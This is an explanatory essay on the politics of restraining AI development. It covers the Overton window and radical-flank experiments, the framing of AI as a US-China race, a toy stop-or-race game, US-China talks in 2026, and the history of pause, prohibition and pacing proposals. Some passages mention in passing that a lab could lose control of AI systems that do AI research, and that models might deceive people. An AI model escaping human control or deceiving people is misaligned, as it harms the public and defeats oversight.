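By analogy, a minister choosing between licences for AI developers and voluntary promises may see licences as the compromise if campaigners are demanding a worldwide ban, even if the ban has no chance of being adopted. If the third proposal is instead to abolish all existing rules, voluntary promises become the compromise.

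Experiments on policy have found something similar. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* reports that the political scientist Simonovits surveyed about 4,000 people on immigration, welfare, abortion and the minimum wage. On wages, the moderate proposals were to raise the federal minimum to $10.10 or keep it at $7.25, and the extreme ones were to raise it to $15.10 or cut it to $5.10. Adding an extreme proposal made the moderate one on the same side look more centrist and made people more likely to prefer it. The effects were fairly small, and Simonovits found no sign that people's own positions had changed.

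A politician who makes an extreme proposal may lose support. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* reports experiments in which 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis judged candidates with different positions and styles. Being extreme reduced candidates' support by an average of 16 percentage points, and people penalised extreme candidates from their own party as well as from the other side. Elected politicians therefore have good reason to leave extreme proposals to campaign groups.

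### Radical allies

Activists have long disagreed about whether a radical group, or "radical flank", helps or harms the moderates on its own side. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone.

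The researchers varied the first group's aims and its tactics separately. In the climate experiment, its aim was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Average rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale): first group radical in tactics | Animal rights: first group peaceful | Climate (100-point scale): first group radical in tactics | Climate: first group peaceful |
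|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.15 | 2.28 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| Identification with it | 4.44 | 4.09 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Support for it | 5.25 | 5.01 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 53.1 | 48.9 |

Radical tactics made the moderates look less radical and increased support for them (d of about 0.14 in both experiments). But they reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it was peaceful. Support for the wider cause did not fall, and the effect on the moderates was similar among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

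Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the AI debate, a group that holds peaceful marches for a permanent worldwide ban has radical aims but moderate tactics, so these results suggest it would do little to increase support for a moderate group that wants compulsory safety tests. Simonovits found that extreme proposals did help moderate ones, perhaps because he asked people to compare policies, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked how they felt about organisations.

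Simpson and colleagues suggest that radicals could harm moderates if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same or closely allied. Moderates might prevent this by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. Timing may also matter. Participants read about both groups in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to see, but someone who hears of the moderates months later may remember only the movement's radical tactics. The researchers tested neither possibility. They did find one hint of guilt by association in the climate experiment, where the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative after they accounted for participants' perceptions of the moderates' popularity.

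Other experiments have produced mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, studied a British campaign about university catering, with 485 participants, and an American campaign against fracking, with 455. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British campaign but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. A movement known mainly for its radicals may therefore lose sympathy that a separate moderate group could have kept.

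### Claims of inevitability

People also dismiss a plan if they think it can't change the outcome. Barnett focuses on institutions partly because he thinks a world run largely by AIs is more or less unavoidable in the long run, so obstructing it may only delay it. He compares this to China in the 19th and early 20th centuries, where he thinks inflexible institutions delayed industrialisation without preventing it and left the country open to foreign domination.

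Even if an outcome is certain, its timing and form may not be. A ten-year delay could be valuable if governments used it to build the institutions that Barnett wants. The claim that AI is inevitable therefore counts against a plan to prevent it forever, but not necessarily against a plan to slow it down.

Believing that something will happen can also make people like it more. Before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of each candidate's chances. Democrats and Republicans rated the other side's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely. If the same is true of AI, repeated claims that nobody can stop it may reduce opposition even among people who dislike the prospect.

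### Beliefs about what others think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view that they wrongly believe is rare. In a 2022 study of 6,119 Americans, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66 to 80 per cent supported major climate policies. On average, respondents guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent did.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. After the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

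Something similar may be true of AI. Most people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment wanted politicians to intervene, and a legislator who thinks this is a fringe view will underestimate her support. But to establish pluralistic ignorance, researchers also have to ask people what they think others believe.

Politicians may be silent about the most extreme risks simply because they have not heard of them. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) thinks that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction from it. Alfour, who devised a campaign to inform them, complains that AI policy organisations care too much about respectability. If he is right about how few people know of the risk, most officials have no hidden concern to reveal, and explaining the risk to them would be more useful than telling them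 that their colleagues are worried. Confidential interviews could help to show whether politicians are hiding their concern or are unaware of the risk.

### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of proposals that people can make in public at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at the Mackinac Center, an American free-market think tank. According to the Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window*, his colleague Joseph Lehman formalised the idea after Overton's death in 2003. Lehman thought that part of a think tank's job was to argue for unpopular ideas until they became popular. People across the political spectrum have since used the theory to justify radical proposals.

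The views politicians can comfortably express about AI have changed more than once. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The summit's lead organiser described the earlier focus on catastrophe as something of a science fiction moment.

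It is easier to say afterwards that the Overton window moved than to predict when it will. Saying that politicians avoided a proposal because it was outside the window is also circular if their avoidance is the only evidence that it was outside. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people in advance which proposals a politician could make without ridicule, then checking whether the answers predict what politicians later propose.

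The theory's most useful prediction is that a sustained campaign for an extreme proposal will make moderate ones more acceptable. Simonovits's results support this in the short term. It would count against the theory if, for example, campaigns for a ban on advanced AI regularly left support for licensing lower than in similar places without a campaign.

In *tlevin's shortform*, the online commentator tlevin argues that parts of the AI safety policy community rely too much on shifting the Overton window and forget that radical proposals can backfire by making their proponents and allies look unreasonable. tlevin says the more effective people in Washington usually look for small reforms. In tlevin's view, these are hard to reverse, and they make the ideal policy look more reasonable because each one leaves less to ask for. tlevin knows of little systematic evidence for either view.

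Defenders of bold proposals cite the events of 2023, when a public letter called for a six-month pause, a group of experts signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Hinton left Google and spoke openly about the dangers. Governments paid more attention afterwards, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just appeared, and the reputations of Hinton and the other experts may have mattered more than the boldness of what they said.

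The theory also predicts that acceptance spreads step by step, so that an unthinkable policy becomes debatable before it becomes law. Some policies do follow this path. Several American states now have minimum wages of $15 or more, close to the figure that Simonovits used as an extreme. In emergencies, policies can skip these steps. In early 2020, many governments closed schools and ordered people to stay at home, measures that hardly anyone had been proposing a few months before. The theory did not predict this sudden change, though a defender can reply that the window jumped. Some people who work on AI safety want detailed proposals ready for the weeks after an AI disaster, because they expect events to change which policies people accept more than arguments do.

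The usual diagram of the window also places all policies on one line. *Seeking Centrists Outside the Overton Window*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that policies differ in many ways at once. Making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, for instance, is not just a milder version of putting them under public ownership. When proposals don't lie on a line, it is hard to predict which ones a radical demand will make look moderate. For now, the Overton window is useful for describing what people can say at a given time, but it does a poor job of predicting what a particular campaign will achieve.

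### How groups settle on a frame

A single window also doesn't show how groups differ. Sociologists use the term "discursive opportunity structure" for the features of a culture that determine which ideas seem sensible or realistic to a particular group at a particular time. A call to halt AI development, for example, may be ordinary on LessWrong, unusual in a parliament and unthinkable at a meeting of investors. Anthis and colleagues contrast this with a political opportunity structure, which concerns access to institutions. Teenagers who can't vote have little political opportunity, but they can still post online or hold a march. AI is a new field with few settled standards for which ideas seem sensible, so people borrow frames from related technologies or from broad moral ideas such as fairness.

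Groups establish these standards partly through framing contests, disputes in which each side tries to make its own frame the accepted one. The best-known model, by the management scholar Sarah Kaplan, describes a contest inside one organisation. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, there are three stages:

1. People put forward frames that appeal to different colleagues.
2. They argue over whether each frame and its supporters are legitimate, and over how well the frame fits other people's interests.
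3. The organisation adopts one frame, or keeps several and postpones its decision.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. The security team calls it a weapon, and the sales team calls it a product. If the head of security has raised false alarms before, colleagues may reject her description because they distrust her. She might do better by arguing that an early release would endanger the company's customers, since the sales team cares about them too. If neither side wins, the company will probably postpone the release, which gives the security team most of what it wanted. If the company released models automatically on a fixed date, the same deadlock would favour the sales team.

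Other researchers have applied the idea to whole industries, including pay television and biofuels. It fits public debate less well, because nobody has the authority to end the contest and different frames can win in different places. Opponents also have more room in public debate to attack a group's legitimacy. Anthis and colleagues mention the tactic of discrediting a group by pointing to its most extreme cases. Opponents could use a movement's radical flank against its moderates in this way.

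### Desirable, feasible and respectable

Someone who calls a plan unrealistic may mean that it would do more harm than good, that nobody could carry it out, or that serious people don't propose it. Each of these judgements needs different evidence.

A treaty to stop companies from training AI systems above a certain size can be judged on its desirability, feasibility and respectability. Its desirability depends on how much danger it would avert and what benefits it would delay. Its feasibility depends on whether inspectors could find hidden data centres and whether enough governments would sign. Its respectability depends on how colleagues, journalists and voters treat a person who proposes it. A plan can be respectable without being feasible, as when governments promise to meet a target they have no means of reaching.

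Respectability can change feasibility when a plan needs many people's cooperation. Suppose a legislator gains b if she backs a plan that passes, and loses c if she backs one that fails. If she thinks the plan will pass with probability p, backing it is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c).

If b is 4 and c is 6, she needs to think the plan has more than a 60 per cent chance. If the plan becomes respectable, a failed attempt will embarrass her less, so c falls. With c at 1, she needs to think the chance is only more than 20 per cent. A legislator who puts the chance at 40 per cent would stay silent in the first case and support the plan in the second, with the same opinion of its merits. Her support may then raise other legislators' estimates of p.

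The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behavior can change suddenly when each member's choice depends on how many others have already acted. Suppose five governments are considering a treaty. One would sign alone, another would sign once one government had, another once two had, and so on, so all five eventually sign. If the first government becomes slightly more cautious and waits for one other to sign, none of them signs. Commentators would probably call the treaty realistic in the first case and a fantasy in the second, even though four of the five governments have the same attitude in both.

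Predicting that nobody will support a plan can help make that true. This gives campaigners a reason to exaggerate their support and opponents a reason to play it down. But a plan's respectability affects its feasibility only insofar as the plan depends on people's willingness to cooperate. If inspectors can't detect hidden data centres, persuading every government that a treaty is sensible won't change that.

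## What does describing AI as a race do to proposals for restraint?

A government deciding whether to limit AI development has to guess what other governments will do. People who describe AI development as a race that their country or company must win assume that their rivals will not stop. They have used this description to argue for military spending, export controls and looser regulation.

### How the race frame spread

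In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark that opens *Killer Apps* (2019), a critique of the arms-race narrative by the Washington think tank CNAS. People in American defence and technology circles soon began to speak of a contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

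Two Cambridge researchers soon saw a danger in describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of both race language and an actual race, including pressure on developers to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The researchers accepted that the language partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and governments were announcing ambitious goals. They also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

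Companies found the race frame useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose data company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told members of Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

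Officials and researchers concerned about advanced AI also used the language of a race. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips the following year. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

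Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on his own industry, while Amodei wanted the government to restrict exports. The race frame therefore fits quite well with restraint, as long as it applies to the rival.

An article in Transformer, a news site about AI, accepts that some people who promote the race framing are sincere. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and the site's editor, so it presents the critics' side. It also discloses that the site's main funder supported two of the research organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy. If someone profits from a claim, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

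### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the measure did not become law. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China. Abiri thinks this reasoning makes governments less ambitious about domestic regulation and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

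He argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained through speed will last, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead may disappear quickly. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. Weaker oversight could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and lead countries to deploy systems they can't control.

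Abiri's point about short leads is also a problem for supporters of restraint. If a rival can close the gap in months, deregulation gains a country little, but a country that halts alone for a year could easily fall behind. His evidence on regulation is also indirect, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules. The word "regulation" covers measures that would have very different effects on speed, such as a two-week safety test and a ban on training larger models.

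Officials and companies use rivalry to argue against AI rules. It is harder to show that this argument caused rules to fail, because many of the same people would have opposed them anyway. The European Union adopted its AI Act even though describing AI as a race was already common.

### The case that the race is real

China says it wants to lead in AI, and its companies are investing heavily. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites this as evidence that a halt by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

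Falling behind could be dangerous even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A government with much better AI could break into a rival's networks, improve its weapons faster and put pressure on smaller countries. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Someone who takes accidents seriously can still reasonably accept some risk of one if they think an authoritarian state with superior AI might otherwise dominate the world permanently.

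Supporters of racing also doubt that a treaty would work. A 2026 online post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that hopes for an international safety treaty seem "fanciful". A government that keeps a treaty while its rival secretly breaks it may be worse off than if neither had signed.

In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He says that the story comes almost entirely from the West and doesn't match how people in China describe AI development, and that the real race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. This is a serious objection to claims about what China intended in 2025, but a weaker guide to what China will do later, because intentions can change. American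 talk of dominance might persuade Chinese leaders that they need to race.

### Four inferences from the metaphor

A race normally has one winner, but AI has many uses, so one country might lead in chips, another in robots and a third in medical software. For this reason, CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, involving many countries and some armed groups. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. A single winner is most plausible if AI systems start to do most AI research, because a company with a small lead might then improve its systems so fast that nobody could catch up, though there might be no winner if the company lost control of those systems.

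Unlike a race, AI development also has no clear finishing line. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and a country that built a powerful model would still have to put it to use in its economy and armed forces. The full automation of AI research might work like a finishing line if it let the leader pull away, but nobody knows whether it would. Some analysts have suggested other comparisons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a contest with several events, in which resilience and risk management are part of a competitive strategy.

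Speed decides who wins a race, so calling AI development a race may lead listeners to treat speed as a virtue there too. Speed sometimes does help, as when a company finds a new kind of cyberattack before its rivals and can warn defenders in time. But unlike a fast runner, who mostly endangers herself, a careless AI developer may endanger people who never chose to take part.

Finally, describing AI as a race suggests that a country that slows down will lose ground. This is true if it stops alone with a rival close behind, but it needn't be true if the country has a large lead or if everyone slows down together. After an accident in motor racing, officials send out a safety car, and the drivers follow it slowly in their existing order. The gaps between them close, so the leader loses an advantage she had earned. An American official could accept that a joint slowdown would be safe and still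 object that it would shrink the American lead.

### A two-player game

Whether restraint is a loss also depends on how dangerous racing is. In an invented game that illustrates this, two identical players, A and B, each decide whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will do. In the table, c is the danger that each racer brings on itself, and A's result is listed before B's.

| | B stops | B races |
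|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −1, 4 − c |
| A races | 4 − c, −1 | 1 − c, 1 − c |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 − c by racing, so racing is better only when c is below 1. If B races, A gets −1 by stopping and 1 − c by racing, so racing is better when c is below 2. There are therefore three cases:

| c | A's result from racing if B stops (stopping gives 3) | A's result from racing if B races (stopping gives −1) | A's best choice |
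|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | race, whatever B does |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | do the same as B |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | stop, whatever B does |

When c is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. With c at 0.5, each gets 0.5 when both race, instead of the 3 each would get if both stopped. A promise to stop isn't enough here, because each player would gain by breaking it.

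When c is between 1 and 2, neither player wants to race alone, but neither wants to stop alone. If A thinks that B will stop with probability p, stopping gives A an average of 3p − (1 − p), and racing gives p(4 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − c). Stopping is better when

p > 2 − c.

With c at 1.5, A should stop if she thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. Suppose she puts the chance at 60 per cent, then hears repeatedly that B is determined to win and lowers it to 30 per cent. She will now race, although her view of the danger hasn't changed. If B changes its mind in the same way, both will race, and each will see the other's racing as proof that it was right to race. The race frame can therefore do the most damage in this middle range, where each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

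### Are the laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma?

In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading laboratory to do capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. He added that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Irving's two reasons: the work had become very dangerous, and if one person or laboratory stopped, others could follow more easily.

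In the invented game, Irving's first reason amounts to a claim that c is above 2, so a laboratory should stop even if its rivals carry on. Irving gave no numbers, but he said his conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was. His second reason can matter even if c is lower. Suppose c is 1.5 and A stops publicly before B decides. B now gets 3 by stopping and 2.5 by racing, so B stops too. If c were 0.5, B would get 3.5 by racing, so it would race.

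In the game, a player who stops escapes the danger, which may not be true of AI. Suppose one racer is enough to bring the full danger on both players. Stopping alone then gives −1 − c, while racing alongside the other still gives 1 − c. Racing is better by 2 points however large c is, because the player who stops suffers the disaster anyway and also loses the competition. This undermines Irving's first reason but not his second, since B would still follow A's example if c were above 1. His argument would then depend heavily on whether other laboratories would follow.

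Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst also quoted by Mowshowitz, believes companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He wants American companies to agree to delay together before anyone tries to solve the problem with China. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree with Irving but said he was much less confident about this than two weeks earlier. He and Irving disagree mainly about how dangerous the work is, and a more detailed game would not settle that.

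*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model, in which two states can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. What each state should do depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. These values determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.

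| World | Outcome | Nearest case in the invented game |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | c below 1 |
| Trust | each pauses if it expects the other to pause | c between 1 and 2 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | c above 2 |
| Subversion | the leader pauses and the other races | none, because the players are identical |

Subversion, the case that supporters of racing fear most, can occur in the invented game if the players judge the danger differently. If A puts c at 2.5 and B puts it at 0.5, A stops and B races. B then expects to gain 3.5, while A gets −1. Convincing only one government of the danger could therefore leave that government behind.

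In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. A politician who says that the winner will take everything therefore also gives listeners a reason to race.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have links to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Its 15 per cent figure is a rough estimate from surveys about several kinds of very bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Their model shows when a pause would serve a state's interests, but it does not solve the problem of checking whether a rival has paused.

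### Experiments and polls

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on this subject as part of a survey of Americans published in 2019. As described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They then randomly assigned some people to read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
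- The risk article said that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

People then said whether they agreed with spending more on military AI and whether they agreed with cooperating with China, even if cooperation meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who favoured one policy were hardly more likely to oppose the other.

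Only the risk article had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. The chapter on the experiment puts the fall at 27 per cent, but GovAI's *Executive summary* calls it slight, so the figure probably does not mean 27 percentage points. The common humanity article contained the same warning about war but had no detectable effect. The difference may be due to the choice of speaker or to chance.

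Zhang and Dafoe measured how a further message affects people who have just read that an arms race is beginning. They could not measure the effect of the race frame itself, because even the control group read about the race. The nationalist article may have failed because it added little to what everyone had already read.

More recent evidence comes mainly from polls. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A majority still preferred stricter regulation, Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. These results are compatible,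 because people can want their country to lead but want regulation more. The Change Research poll doesn't show how much mentioning China reduced support for regulation, because measuring that would require asking a similar group the same question without mentioning China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study covering several countries, found that people generally preferred safety to innovation, but that this preference was weakest in China and India. The study suggests that people there may place more value on economic growth from technology, a motive that would have little to do with a race.

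A better experiment on the race frame would give everyone the same facts about American and Chinese AI, but describe it to some people as a race and to others as competition or a shared problem. It would also ask participants how likely they think China would be to honour an agreement, because in the invented game that expectation can decide whether a player stops.

### The replies to the slowdown calls of September 2026

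On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. American officials replied by pointing to China. Trump said that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would take away the country's competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, a position that leaves little room for any safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China, which leaves room for safety rules that don't slow American companies much.

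Chinese commentators used the same rivalry to question Amodei's motives. Global Times, a Chinese state-media newspaper, quoted experts who said that both the calls for a slowdown and the refusals aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. They could point to the essay, in which Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering" and confrontation, and called for open and inclusive development.

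Global Times criticised zero-sum thinking but also reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. A state newspaper's choice of experts to quote is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its officials privately think about the danger.

Both replies make the other side seem less likely to stop. American officials presented a slowdown as a gift to China, and the Chinese experts as an American trick. Neither reply addresses whether a slowdown that both countries could verify would make them safer. Amodei himself had called China's possible refusal the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

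### US-China talks since September

Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise describe almost the same agreement.

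On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

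Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the day of the meeting, however, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

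These talks are evidence against the claim that rivals can't cooperate on AI safety at all. Like many of the Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the two governments seem to regard competition and cooperation as compatible. But none of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Reports of serious incidents might lead the two governments to judge the danger more similarly, but a government that wanted to slow down would still need a way to check that the other was doing the same.

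## Does it matter whether slowing AI is called a shutdown, a pause or pacing?

Since 2023, people who want to slow AI development have asked for a pause, a shutdown, a prohibition and, most recently, pacing. The words suggest different amounts of restraint. A pause suggests that development will stop and later resume, while pacing suggests that it will continue without stopping. But proposals with different names sometimes ask for nearly the same thing, and people can use one name for very different plans.

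### Pause and shutdown in 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". According to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), Elon Musk and the other signatories urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols. Laboratories could have kept selling and studying their existing models during the pause, but no leading laboratory announced one.

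Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track the sale of AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Anthropic offered a conditional version in September. In its responsible scaling policy, it promised to adopt stronger safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability, and to pause further scaling or delay releases if the models advanced faster than it could follow its own safety procedures. In the same year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a similar scheme for the whole industry, in which developers would pause each time a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

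Some people who wanted a complete stop saw the company policies as an obstacle. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe complained that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly promoted responsible scaling because it seemed more feasible. They said Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted such policies, had described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe wrote that, as a result, people kept telling them they were a minority and there was an acceptable way to carry on.

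Leahy and Gabe's evidence came from their own conversations, and several commenters disagreed with them. One said it wasn't dishonest to support a second-best policy, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The same commenter objected that Leahy and Gabe had defined "lying" to include keeping quiet about one's views, which forced opponents to defend themselves against a loaded word. Another asked whether most people at the organisations in question wanted all progress to stop, since if they didn't, their silence reflected ordinary disagreement.

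The complaint is plausible, because a middle option can draw support away from the options on either side. But the policy Leahy and Gabe attacked also included a promise to pause, which campaigners could later hold the company to.

### The case against a pause

In September 2023, the same forum held a debate about a pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. In Belrose's view, safety researchers would lose the chance to test their ideas on the most advanced models, and development would move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so companies might make a sudden leap when it ended, leaving society less time to adapt than gradual progress would.

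Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He doubts that the extra time would have been useful, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he says, was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research.

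Amodei's argument is strongest if the time gained by slowing down is used for technical research. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to hire inspectors or work out how to track chips, no matter how weak the models were. He accepts that slower progress now would also give the public more time to deliberate.

Belrose's worries about foreign rivals and a sudden leap apply to pacing too. A company that must wait 90 days before using a new model can buy chips in the meantime, and a rival abroad can keep training. If pacing has smaller side effects, that is because it restricts less, and an equally restrictive pause would have the same advantage.

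### From "we can't stop the bus" to pacing

In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Amodei wrote that the forces behind AI progress were too powerful to stop. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he added. Some readers objected that he had dismissed a pause without arguing against it, as if all serious people already agreed. They have a point about this passage. He may be right, but a reader who accepts his claim has no reason to examine any plan for stopping. One critic also noticed that the essay included something close to a short, well-timed pause under another name. Amodei wanted democracies to build a lead that they could use as a "security buffer".

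In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement allowed for lifting the prohibition once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, although "prohibition" sounds more permanent than "pause". The demand was also narrower than the 2023 letter's, because companies could have kept training more powerful models that fell short of superintelligence.

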